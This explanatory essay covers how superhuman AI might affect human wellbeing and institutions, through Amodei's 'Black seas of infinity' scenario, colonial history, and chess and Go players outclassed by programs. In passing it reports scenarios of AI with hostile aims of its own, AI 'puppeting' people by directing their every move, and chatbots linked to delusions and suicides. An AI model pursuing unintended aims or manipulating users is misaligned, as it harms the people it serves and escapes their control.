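# How superhuman machine knowledge and capability could affect people and institutions

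## What is the worry?

The worry is that an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any person could harm people even if it did what they asked, gave correct answers, and was neither hostile nor misused. People could lose confidence in their own worth, stop exercising judgement, or learn things they would have been happier not knowing. Their courts and schools could fall behind events. Most writing on the dangers of AI is instead about machines that turn on their makers, or people who use machines as weapons.

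*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the familiar worry most starkly. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, they argue that nobody knows how to make an advanced AI act in line with human interests, so anyone who builds a superhuman one with anything like present methods dooms everyone. On that view, it hardly matters how people would fare alongside an obedient superhuman machine, because nobody will get one. The less familiar worry assumes that engineers will succeed in building one.

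### Terms

A machine has superhuman capability in a field when it outperforms the best human experts. A machine can be superhuman in one field and not in others. Computers were better than everyone at arithmetic decades before they could write a passable paragraph. Superintelligence is a broader idea. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of machines, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in using the word for an intellect that outstrips humans in almost all meaningful fields.

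Near-omniscient knowledge means being able to get from machines the correct answer to almost any question that has one. That includes questions about particular people and their futures, such as whether a spouse is lying or which disease a healthy man will die of.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend, or what is good for them. These can differ, since a system that gives a lonely man endless flattering company may be doing exactly what he intends but not what is good for him. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend.

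Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. It includes mood, satisfaction, purpose and control over one's own choices, so the same change can raise one component and lower another.

### Amodei's "Black seas of infinity"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, gave a prominent statement of the worry in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way that a person can, carries out tasks of hours, days or weeks on its own, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such minds appeared in one country around 2027. Four of his five answers are AI with hostile aims of its own, use by people bent on destruction, use by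 people bent on seizing power, and economic disruption.

Amodei's fifth answer, under the title "Black seas of infinity", covers indirect effects. He supposes that society has dealt with all the other risks and begun to enjoy the benefits. The remaining worry is that a century of scientific and economic progress would arrive in a decade, and that the problems it causes would arrive just as fast. He calls this part a catchall for unknown unknowns and gives three examples.

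One worry is rapid progress in biology, which might greatly lengthen human life and might also make it possible to raise human intelligence or radically alter the body. Amodei gives the example of a treatment that could make people smarter but also more unstable or power-hungry. He also finds the risks of "uploads", human minds running as software, disquieting. In each of these cases the AI works as intended, and the danger comes from what it helps people invent.

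Another worry is unhealthy change to daily life, which Amodei thinks could come about through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". He sees early hints in reports of "AI psychosis" (delusional episodes linked to chatbot use), in suicides that people attribute to AI, and in romantic attachments to chatbots. He extrapolates from these to an AI that invents a religion and converts millions, a population addicted in some way to AI company, and people whom an AI "puppets" by watching their every move and telling them what to do and say. The puppet case is the most instructive because the person's life goes well by outward measures and lacks only freedom and any pride in accomplishment. The harm is severe if wellbeing includes control over one's own choices, but someone who equates wellbeing with good mood will see none. Amodei's remedy is to give models a real concern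 for their users' long-term interests, of a kind that thoughtful people would endorse. He says this requires more of Anthropic's "constitution", the document that sets out the character it wants its models to have, than preventing rebellion does.

His last example is human purpose, about which he is fairly hopeful. He argues that people don't need to be the best in the world at something to find meaning, and that they can find it over long periods in stories and projects they love. But society would have to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile, and he acknowledges that it may handle that transition badly.

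Amodei lists defences against economic disruption, including better data on job losses and progressive taxation. For the indirect effects, he hopes that a trustworthy AI, working on people's behalf and free from control by any oppressive government, could itself foresee and prevent these problems, though he says this is not guaranteed. This hope is also in tension with the puppet case, because a society that needs an AI to tell it when it relies too heavily on AI has already accepted some of the dependence he fears.

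The essay is a scenario by a man whose company sells the technology, and he writes that he does not mean to suggest it is certain or even likely. Apart from the chatbot cases, he gives no observations to support the three examples.

### Earlier warnings from psychology

Some years earlier, Joachim Diederich's *The Psychology of Artificial Superintelligence* (2021) had examined what living with a superior intelligence would be like and how exposure to advanced AI would change human wellbeing. Diederich, who worked at the University of Queensland's school of information technology and electrical engineering, wrote from a clinical psychologist's viewpoint and drew on developments in brain–computer interfaces, military AI, digital clones and "explainable AI" (methods that let people see why a system reached its answer). The book introduces a theory of "universal solicitation", the pull that a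 technology exerts on people to use it in every part of life. This closely fits Amodei's talk of consensual transactions, since the harm builds up through use that people choose without being compelled. The book was published in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT brought conversational AI to a mass audience, so Diederich was writing before most of the evidence existed.

*Psychological and Psychosocial Consequences of Super Disruptive A.I* (Luxton and Watson, 2023) treats the question as a public health issue. It includes the displacement and disenfranchisement of workers among the health risks, and makes recommendations to clinicians and politicians as well as developers.

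Drob (2024), a psychologist at Fielding Graduate University, puts the worry more bluntly in *The Forbidden Planet*. He calls it almost certain that AI will unravel the relationships, creative work and institutions that make people human. This is his main concern, though he does not rule out that AI will run amok. He supports his prediction with a survey of products, covering artificial boyfriends and girlfriends, image generators, faked video and simulated conversations with the dead. These products show that the means exist, but he offers no measurements of whether they have the effect he predicts.

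### Routes to harm

These writers bundle together several mechanisms, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the rest.

The simplest worry is being surpassed. People learn that a machine is better at something they took pride in, and the comparison hurts even if their income and daily routine stay the same. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* adds AI to Sigmund Freud's list of discoveries that removed humans from a privileged place. The list included the work of Copernicus and Darwin and Freud's own psychoanalysis, and Freud described the reaction to such discoveries as trauma. On this account, grief is a normal response and it can end, because the last of the five stages is acceptance and few people today are distressed by what Copernicus discovered.

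Losing a useful role would hurt even a person with no vanity, because other people would no longer need her. The loss can extend beyond work to public life. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the other side of the tidal wave* wants a world in which humans have agency and history feels as though people are shaping it. The opposite is usually called disempowerment, a loss of real influence over one's own beliefs, choices or society, whether or not anyone intended it.

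Superhuman machine knowledge could harm people by revealing truths they are better off not knowing. A correct forecast of an incurable illness can spoil the healthy years before it, and a machine that exposes every small deception could end friendships that had lasted despite them. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information.

Another worry is that people will come to rely on AI because its judgment is better than theirs. Drob tells a story that shows how reasonable such reliance can be. The secretary of the Lubavitcher Rebbe, leader of a large Hasidic movement, telephoned him to ask whether a woman should reject an otherwise suitable match because the man had genital herpes. Drob had studied the psychology of the condition, but the Rebbe did not want his opinion. He wanted Drob to ask three other published researchers what they would tell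 their own daughters, and he would follow the majority. Drob notes that an AI could consult the entire literature in the same way and might give the best advice available while having no feelings or values of its own. If the advice really is better, following it makes sense each time. The harm appears only over many decisions, as deskilling (losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work) and as a life that someone else has in effect chosen. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* quotes Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, warning in November 2026 against a gradual slide into letting AI "decide what is best for us".

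Being swayed differs from taking good advice because the person's beliefs change through skilful persuasion, whatever the merits of the case. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman expects AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, which he says may lead to "very strange outcomes".

Finally, institutions may fall behind. Courts, journals, schools and legislatures work at a speed that suits human output, and laws, customs and organisations take time to adjust to technical change, a delay called cultural lag. In a small example from 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of machine-written mathematical papers. Prominent mathematicians complained that the company had turned their community into an unpaid checking department, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите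 учени*.

### What exists in late 2026

AI most clearly exceeds strong human work on tasks that a computer can score automatically. Programs passed the best chess and Go players years ago, and some mathematical results from 2026 fit the same pattern. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a scientific programming trial in which each system had up to twelve hours to improve a working program. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert's version on 86 of 100 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81, though each system had one attempt per task and one expert's solution is not necessarily the best that humans can do. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that coding agents beat the best published result on every scientific machine-learning benchmark in its suite, mostly through engineering optimisation and much less through scientific reasoning.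 AI does worse on professional work with mixed documents. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) covers a test by Google DeepMind and the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, with 200 tasks that would each take a specialist three to eight hours, such as checking the drawings of a five-storey building for doors and windows that do not match. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder requirements on a weighted average. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored just 12% on difficult tasks in fields that include chip design, biology and law. These low scores do not prove that experts would do better, but they suggest that nobody should yet rely on AI for such work without checking it.

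Fluent answers make near-omniscient knowledge seem closer than it is. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall in economically relevant fields, the most accurate model in autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. The leader in April, GPT-5.5, answered 57% correctly, so progress is quick if the question set stayed the same. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that models answer the 3,000 questions without tools, so a person whose chatbot can search the web will often get better results than these figures imply. Even so, recalling facts is far short of being able to predict events such as whom a stranger will marry.

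Altman made a much larger claim in the November speech that Daily Sabah covers. He said that within the year AI had gone from mostly less smart than the smartest scientist to mostly smarter. Dir.bg points out that he gave no concrete evidence. The uneven test results fit a narrower claim, that AI now outperforms experts on some well-specified tasks.

Several of the routes to harm therefore involve systems that people already use. Researchers can study game players who are far weaker than a program, people who confide in a chatbot every day, doctors who get an automated second opinion, and editors who receive more submissions than they can read. Other claims concern things that do not exist: a machine better than everyone at everything, an adviser that is right about every part of a person's life, an economy in which nobody's work is necessary. Most of Amodei's examples are of this second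 kind, except for the chatbot cases. He wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further off, and that many of its social consequences might take a few years longer.

How much we can learn about that future from present evidence depends on whether AI stays uneven. Amodei thinks models are improving fairly uniformly and developers fix most weaknesses within months, so the gaps may not matter in the end. If he is right, studies of chess players and doctors cover only a milder case, in which a person outclassed in one field can turn to another. He makes the same point about employment. Farm workers could move to factories, but a machine that matches the general range of human thinking would also be good at the new jobs. If AI stays uneven, people will still lead in some fields, and much of the worry reduces to how people adjust in one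 field at a time, as some professions have already had to do.

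## What do past encounters with more powerful cultures show?

Whole societies have also had to adjust when they met more powerful ones. Some collapsed, and their history is the basis for the oldest argument that contact with a superior intelligence is dangerous even when it intends no harm.

The best-known version of this comparison comes from a study plan that NASA, the US space agency, commissioned in 1959 from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, on how space exploration would affect society. Michael, Baranson and colleagues (1960) gave one paragraph of the resulting report, *Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities*, to the discovery of intelligent life elsewhere. They expected any discovery within twenty years to come by radio telescope, though explorers might also find artefacts on the Moon or another planet. They called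 the effect on attitudes and values unpredictable, but added that some societies "sure of their own place in the universe" had disintegrated on meeting a superior one, while others had survived in changed form.

The Brookings team also reported speculation that scientists and engineers might be the most devastated group, because their professions are the ones most closely identified with mastering nature and a superior species could make their theories obsolete. The companion volume, *Footnotes for Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (1960), includes a warning that news of extraterrestrial life would be "electrifying" for fundamentalist religious sects.

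The evidence for this was thin. Michael and colleagues named no society that had disintegrated, and they admitted that their speculation rested on research limited by time, money and social theory. They had interviewed more than 200 people, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead reviewed part of the draft, so the claim may reflect what anthropologists of the day considered common knowledge. Even if it is true, it shows only that collapse can happen. In the familiar cases the stronger society also brought smallpox, guns and settlers, so a useful test for AI would be a case in which people suffered almost entirely from being outclassed.

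### Melanesia

In *The Psychological Factor* (1922), the English anthropologist and physician W. H. R. Rivers tried to explain why the people of Melanesia, a region of islands in the south-west Pacific, were dying out. One missionary estimated that the Banks and Torres Islands had lost at least half their population in twenty years.

Rivers blamed colonial officials and missionaries for banning customs without finding out what purpose they served. His main example is head-hunting on Eddystone, a small island in the Solomons now called Simbo. The islanders needed heads as offerings to ancestral ghosts, for instance when they built a chief's house or a new canoe. A raid lasted a few weeks, but the preparations could take years. People built canoes for it and held rites and feasts, which gave them reasons to grow crops and raise pigs. When the British stopped the raids, much of this work no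 longer had a purpose. Rivers concluded that the islanders had lost interest in life. He believed that disease and alcohol were only the immediate causes of death in Melanesia, and that loss of interest made them so destructive.

Rivers's best evidence is a set of family trees covering almost everyone on Eddystone. In the oldest generation, 207 marriages had produced 447 children. In the next, 295 marriages produced only 379, and the share of childless marriages rose from 19.4% to 46.1%. Most of the usual causes of population decline were absent. Rivers knew of no very severe epidemic on the island. It had never had a white missionary, the people drank little alcohol, and few had left to work elsewhere. He thought couples across Melanesia were using abortion and contraception to avoid having children, and he reported that people asked why they should bring children into the world only "to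 work for the white man".

He also pointed to places where the population was holding steady. In some, people had fought off Europeans and kept their old way of life. In others, they had taken up Christianity with enthusiasm, which he thought gave them a new interest to replace the old ones.

Disease explains much of this pattern equally well. Rivers listed measles, dysentery and venereal disease among the infections that Europeans had brought to people with no previous exposure. Islands that kept Europeans out would have kept out many of their germs too. In the Christian areas, numbers rose after an initial drop, as they might in any population that had come through its worst epidemics. Even Eddystone is an uncertain case, because venereal disease existed there. Rivers judged that it had done little harm, but he had spent only several months on the island, and an infection can make people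 sterile without making them visibly ill.

Colonial labour recruitment is another rival explanation. A review in The Spectator (1923) of the volume containing Rivers's essay described men who signed on with planters for three years or more, were celibate during the years when they were fittest to raise children, and came home as strangers. Rivers called the older labour trade, which took islanders to Australia and elsewhere, one of civilisation's blackest crimes. He thought firearms had made local warfare deadlier but had killed relatively few people in Melanesia.

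Some of Rivers's contemporaries did not share his view. Speiser (1922), in *Decadence and Preservation in the New Hebrides*, suspected that decline began before white settlement and that settlement then sped it up. Rivers found no good evidence of an earlier decline. Hopkins (1922), in *Depopulation in the Solomon Islands*, drew on about fourteen years there and thought the decline had many causes. *Population Problems of the Pacific* summarises a later discussion in Sydney, whose participants still considered the psychological factor important but tended to give more weight to food.

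Rivers's weakest claim is that Melanesians could die within days merely from believing they were under a spell. He relied heavily on what long-term residents told him, and he generalised about "lowly peoples". Widmer, who has studied the demography of the period, argues that researchers held more rigidly to supposed psychological and intellectual differences when they wrote about Melanesians. Demoralisation probably lowered the birth rate, since people gave reasons for not wanting children. But the reason Rivers quotes is about who would own the children's labour, so it is evidence of dispossession as much as of lost interest.

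### First Nations in British Columbia

Much better data exist for British Columbia, where Canadian governments had suppressed the languages and religions of the First Nations (indigenous peoples) and taken away parents' right to raise and educate their own children. Chandler and Lalonde, in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), used coroners' records of every suicide in the province from 1987 to 1992. Among people aged 15 to 24, the annual suicide rate was 24.0 per 100,000 overall and 108.4 for First Nations youth.

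The authors then compared the province's 196 bands, or local First Nations communities. They looked for six signs that a band was preserving its culture or taking back control of its affairs, and calculated youth suicide rates for bands with and without each sign.

| Sign | Rate per 100,000 where present | Rate where absent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Most pupils in band-run schools | 71.1 | 116.2 |
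| Early action on land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Some control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| A building for cultural use | 99.4 | 128.7 |

Communities with none of the six signs had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, while those with all six had no youth suicides in the study period. Five of the signs concern control of land, services or government. The only purely cultural sign, having a building for cultural use, was associated with one of the smaller differences in suicide rates.

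These figures need careful reading because they are based on few deaths. The study emphasizes that 111 bands had no youth suicides, but if the 97 deaths had fallen at random on 196 communities of equal size, about 120 would have had none. To answer this objection, the study groups the bands into 29 larger tribal councils. Six councils still had no youth suicides and the highest rate was 633, a spread that is harder to put down to chance. The self-government result also depends on few deaths. It implies about two among some 2,200 young people, compared with about thirteen at the rate in other communities.

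The cause is uncertain too. These are raw comparisons, and Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that a third factor might explain both community control and low suicide rates. A band with more money or better leaders, for example, might find it easier both to win self-government and to look after its teenagers. Still, the pattern held when Chandler and Lalonde repeated the analysis with data from 1993 to 2000 (*Cultural Continuity as a Protective Factor against Suicide in First Nations Youth*, 2008).

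The researchers think people protect their lives because they see the future as their own. Adolescents are already changing fast, and a culture in disarray gives them less to help them see that future as theirs. In earlier interviews, the researchers had asked young people to explain how they remained the same person over time. Of about 50 who were actively suicidal, 84% could give no reason, whereas psychiatric patients of the same age who were not suicidal always could. This fits the theory, though suicidal despair could itself make people unable to answer the question.

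All the bands had lived under the same two governments, but their young people fared very differently. These results challenge the idea that meeting a stronger culture determines what happens to a people.

### Societies that rebuilt

In *Revitalization Movements* (1956), the American anthropologist Anthony Wallace used that term for deliberate, organised efforts by members of a society to build a more satisfying culture. In the typical sequence he described, war, epidemic or foreign rule makes a stable society's usual ways of coping fail, and more and more people come under stress. Some turn to drink or violence, others become passive, and the customs that held people together stop making sense. Recovery often starts when one person, commonly after a vision, reworks old beliefs into a new code. Followers spread the code and adjust it when they meet resistance. If enough people adopt it and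 it helps them cope, the society settles into a new stable state.

Wallace's best-known example is the Seneca of New York, who by the 1790s had lost most of their land and were struggling with alcohol. In 1799 Handsome Lake, a Seneca man who had been a heavy drinker, began to report visions. He preached against drink, kept the old ceremonies, and encouraged men to farm, which had been women's work. Many Seneca gave up alcohol, and his religion still has followers. The Christian islands that impressed Rivers may have gone through something similar.

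Such movements can also end in disaster. In 1856 and 1857 many Xhosa in southern Africa killed their cattle because a prophecy promised that the dead would then rise and their troubles would end. Tens of thousands starved. Wallace's sequence therefore describes how recovery happens when it does, but recovery is not guaranteed.

Japan adapted before it reached that point. American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, and treaties soon took away its control over tariffs and its right to try foreigners in its own courts. After 1868 a new government, ruling in the name of the Meiji emperor, sent senior leaders abroad to compare institutions. It hired foreign engineers and teachers on contract and replaced them with Japanese as soon as it could. Japan regained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899 and full control of tariffs in 1911.

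Even in Japan, the standard success story, the change was hard on the samurai. This hereditary warrior class lost its status, its stipends and the right to wear swords. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the government put the revolt down with heavy loss of life.

Japan had advantages that Melanesia lacked. Its government could act for the whole country, its people had long experience of smallpox, and no foreign power conquered it. Japanese students could also learn what the foreigners knew, and within a generation many were doing the foreigners' jobs. People may never be able to catch up with a superhuman machine in this way. But the hired engineers worked for the Japanese government, and an aligned AI would be more like them than like a colonial governor.

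### News of extraterrestrial life

Psychologists have since tried to test the scenario that worried the Brookings team. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues asked 501 people, recruited online, to write about how they and humanity would respond to the discovery of microbes from another world. Another 256 read a real newspaper article about either possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite or synthetic life created in a laboratory. The researchers used software to count words related to positive emotion, negative emotion, reward and risk.

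Positive words clearly outnumbered negative ones, and words about reward outnumbered words about risk. People expected their own reactions to be more positive than humanity's. They also responded more positively to the Martian microbes than to synthetic life, which is a small hint that people may be more troubled by something humans have made than by something they have found.

These results are evidence against the idea that any news of alien life would cause panic. They provide little evidence about how people would react to meeting a superior intelligence, because microbes don't threaten anyone's job or self-respect. The participants were also Americans writing brief responses online, and first reactions to a news story are a poor guide to how people will feel after living with a change for ten years. Michael and colleagues had expected reactions to vary greatly between cultures and to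 depend on the kind of communication.

### What carries over to AI

Epidemics and conquest by settlers probably caused most of the deaths in the historical cases, but a machine brings no new infections and has no settlers who want land. The collapse of colonised peoples is therefore a poor guide to how badly things could go with an obedient AI. Conquest by people would still be possible if one country used AI as a weapon to dominate others.

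The problem of adapting to rapid change also applies to AI, and may be worse. Japan took about half a century to adjust its institutions and recover its full legal standing. Amodei's scenario allows only about a decade, so cultural lag would matter more. But none of these cases compares fast and slow contact under otherwise equal conditions, so the danger of speed is a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

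Past losses of status are a partial guide to how people might react to being outclassed by AI. The head-hunters of Eddystone and the samurai both lost the activities that had made them important, and some mathematicians have described grief at what machines did in their field in 2026. But the samurai also lost their incomes, and the islanders lost their independence. History therefore offers no clean measure of how much it hurts to be outclassed when nothing else changes. AI would also outclass everyone at once, which might make the loss easier for people who judge themselves mainly against their neighbours, but would be little comfort to those whose sense of worth came from being the best.

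Loss of control over institutions is the feature with the best evidence behind it, and the one that good intentions are least likely to prevent. Canadian governments took control of First Nations schools and services by force. With AI, a school board or health service might hand over its decisions willingly, because the machine's decisions were better. It is unclear whether giving up control by consent does the same damage, since the British Columbian communities were recovering powers taken without their permission. But their experience is a reason for caution about judging such a handover only by whether the service improves. A band-run school could matter to its pupils because their own community ran it, even if it taught no better than a provincial one.

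## What happened to chess and Go players after machines beat them?

Chess and Go players offer a cleaner test than colonial history of what it is like to be outclassed, because people kept running the tournaments after machines beat the champions. Chess players have lived with superhuman machines for more than twenty years and Go players for ten.

### The defeats

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It used brute force, calculating 200 million moves a second (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*). By the early 2000s top players said they could no longer beat the best programs on an ordinary PC. The program Stockfish is now rated about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player (Jacobs, *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*). If programs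 and people shared one rating scale, Carlsen could expect to score about one point in every hundred games against Stockfish.

Machines took longer to beat the best players at Go, in which players place stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Janjevic's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016) reports that Lee said on the day the match ended that humans could still challenge the program. A year later the world number one, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a stronger version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and learned by playing itself, won 89 of 100 games against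 the version that had beaten Ke.

In July 2026, in the most recent measure of the gap, world number one Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, a free program that many professionals train with. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. He had put his chances at around 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), but he won two games and lost one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as unsure that he could win consistently even with that handicap. Before the series, he had said that winning an even game was impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

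### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019, aged 36, having won 18 international and 32 domestic titles (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide*, 2019). He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one again, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". CNN (2019) reported that he attributed his one win over AlphaGo to a probable bug.

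Lee Sedol had reasons to retire besides AI. According to Futurism, he complained that the Korean professional league mishandled money and that his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan. Kazinform's *Go master Lee Se-dol, the only human to beat AI AlphaGo, retires* reports that he had already hinted at retirement in March 2019, after losing to Ke Jie. AI was probably still an important reason, because he kept returning to the subject. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he said in 2024 that people used to feel awe at originality and that much of this had vanished. In the same newspaper's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he compared learning Go from a program to looking at the answer sheet.

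Lee sounds more cheerful now. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* quotes him as saying in March 2026, "The human game can continue," though he was speaking at an AI start-up's product demonstration, where he was unlikely to express regret. In August, according to 연 (2026), *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*, he described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI and told others not to panic.

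### Training with a machine

Korean Go professionals used to improve by playing a strong colleague and going over the game together. Many now analyse their games with KataGo, which marks its preferred move with a blue spot, and try to work out why that move is best. *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, in the Korean daily 세계일보, reports that players have dropped most of the traditional opening sequences, and that Sosohoe, a long-established study group for professionals, has lost its base. When professionals teach, they now explain the program's answer rather than supplying the right answer themselves.

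Measures of playing strength do not capture the loss of a group to review games with. A commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, complains that programs are unsatisfying review partners because they are too strong and cannot talk about the game. According to the commenter, players use them anyway and lose the company of other players.

Jacobs describes how chess grandmasters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with a program. Draws have become more common among top players, and all twelve classical games of the 2018 world championship were drawn. Carlsen gave up the title after his 2021 defence, citing a lack of motivation, and now promotes freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position so that memorised openings are of little use. Some younger players deliberately play slightly inferior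 moves because opponents are less likely to have studied the replies.

Programs also helped players who lived far from good teachers. Bilalić and colleagues note that the record for youngest grandmaster, the highest title in chess, fell from 15 years and 6 months in 1958 to 12 years and 4 months. They credit both stronger programs and the internet.

### Did people play better?

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the researchers used KataGo to find its preferred move and estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one actually played. The quality score is 100 minus the difference between those chances in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%,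 the player scores 97.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. A game that first did so at move 10 scored 50, and one that did so at move 20 scored 40.

The quality of Go players' moves had barely changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before superhuman programs, a new move was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than a comparable familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11 points, so new moves were only about 0.1 points worse.

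This study uses KataGo to evaluate play, and many of the later players trained with it, so some of the gain may reflect players copying the moves it favours. But KataGo is so much stronger than any human that its evaluations are probably a good guide. A before-and-after comparison also cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. Better evidence comes from an earlier study that Bilalić and colleagues describe. Go players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while those in the Korean army, who had no access, did not.

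TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues instead in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data show minimal impact on human performance. But the study covers the first 60 moves of a game, of which each player makes 30, so by KataGo's estimate a gain of 0.6 points per move would add up to an advantage of about 18 points over an opponent who had not improved. Players don't see this in their results because their opponents improved too.

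Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no such jump. The chess programs of the late 2010s, which use neural networks as AlphaGo did, had no significant effect on the best players. One likely reason is that chess players had already been learning from superhuman programs for years.

### Understanding or memory?

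Go players who improve only by memorising a machine's moves have learned less than their scores suggest. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained players' improvement. They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice and found that the rest had improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also did better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised line would no longer apply.

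Memory may still explain more than these tests suggest. Go players memorise local sequences, often in one corner, and a familiar corner can appear on a board that is new as a whole. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how Shin Jin-seo followed one of these sequences without error for more than 50 moves in his second game against KataGo, which settled a quarter of the board. Later he could either connect his stones safely or cut a large white group in two. He had planned to avoid fighting, but he judged that he had enough time left on his clock, so he made the cut and secured his lead. That decision took judgement, though memory had helped him reach a position where he could take the risk.

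Professionals still find many of the programs' moves hard to explain. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes an attempt to teach people the ideas behind such moves. The researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but with only four people, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding the concepts and how much from practice.

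### Players, money and cheating

People kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million registered members at the end of 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts are inactive. The pandemic and a popular television series, *The Queen's Gambit*, contributed a lot to this growth, so it shows only that chess can become more popular even when people can't beat the best programs.

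The evidence on Go is mixed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* calls the programs a boon, because Lee's defeat made the game better known and good teaching tools followed. But Myongji University in South Korea stopped admitting students to its Go degree from 2025, partly because fewer people were playing.

Prize money at the top has survived but hasn't grown much. The 1990 world chess championship, seven years before Deep Blue's victory, had a prize fund of $3 million, partly because of Cold War interest. The 2024 match had $2.5 million, less than half as much after inflation. In Go, the first prize of the Ing Cup, a major international tournament, was $400,000 in both 1988 and 2024. Shin Jin-seo earned 250 million won (roughly $170,000) and a car from his three games against KataGo. Sponsors will evidently still pay for people to play, even against a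 machine that has to give them a handicap to make the game close.

Cheating is a more lasting problem, because a phone can now give any player better moves than the world champion's. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in face-to-face play. Chess.com concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but it found no direct evidence that he cheated in the game against Carlsen. The Korean Go association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year in 2020 for using a program in an online match.

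Organisers use metal detectors, delayed broadcasts and statistical checks against computer-assisted cheating, but these cannot remove all suspicion. An honest player who finds a brilliant move may now have to defend it as their own. In 1997, Kasparov made the opposite accusation, that IBM had given its machine human help.

### Why being surpassed can hurt

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people judge their abilities by comparing themselves with others, usually those near their level, and that they tend to stop comparing as the gap grows. By this account, losing to a far better machine should hurt less than losing to a slightly better colleague.

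Abraham Tesser's self-evaluation maintenance model, which he developed in the 1980s, adds two conditions. Another person's success hurts most when they are close to us and the skill matters to how we see ourselves. If the skill doesn't matter to how we see ourselves, a close person's success makes us proud. In a 1980 experiment, Tesser and Jonathan Smith asked people to give clues in a word game to friends and strangers. Participants helped friends more than strangers when the game seemed unimportant, but gave friends harder clues than strangers when they believed it measured important abilities.

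Suppose a woman is the best Go player at her club, and her younger brother starts to beat her narrowly. The losses hurt because she is close to him, Go matters to her, and the gap in skill is small enough to invite comparison. She can train harder, see less of him, or decide that Go was never so important. If he had won a cooking competition instead, she would have boasted about it. Now suppose she loses to KataGo. Go matters to her as much as before, but she has no close relationship with the program, and the gap in skill is enormous. She is still the best player at her club, and the model predicts that the loss will cause her little pain.

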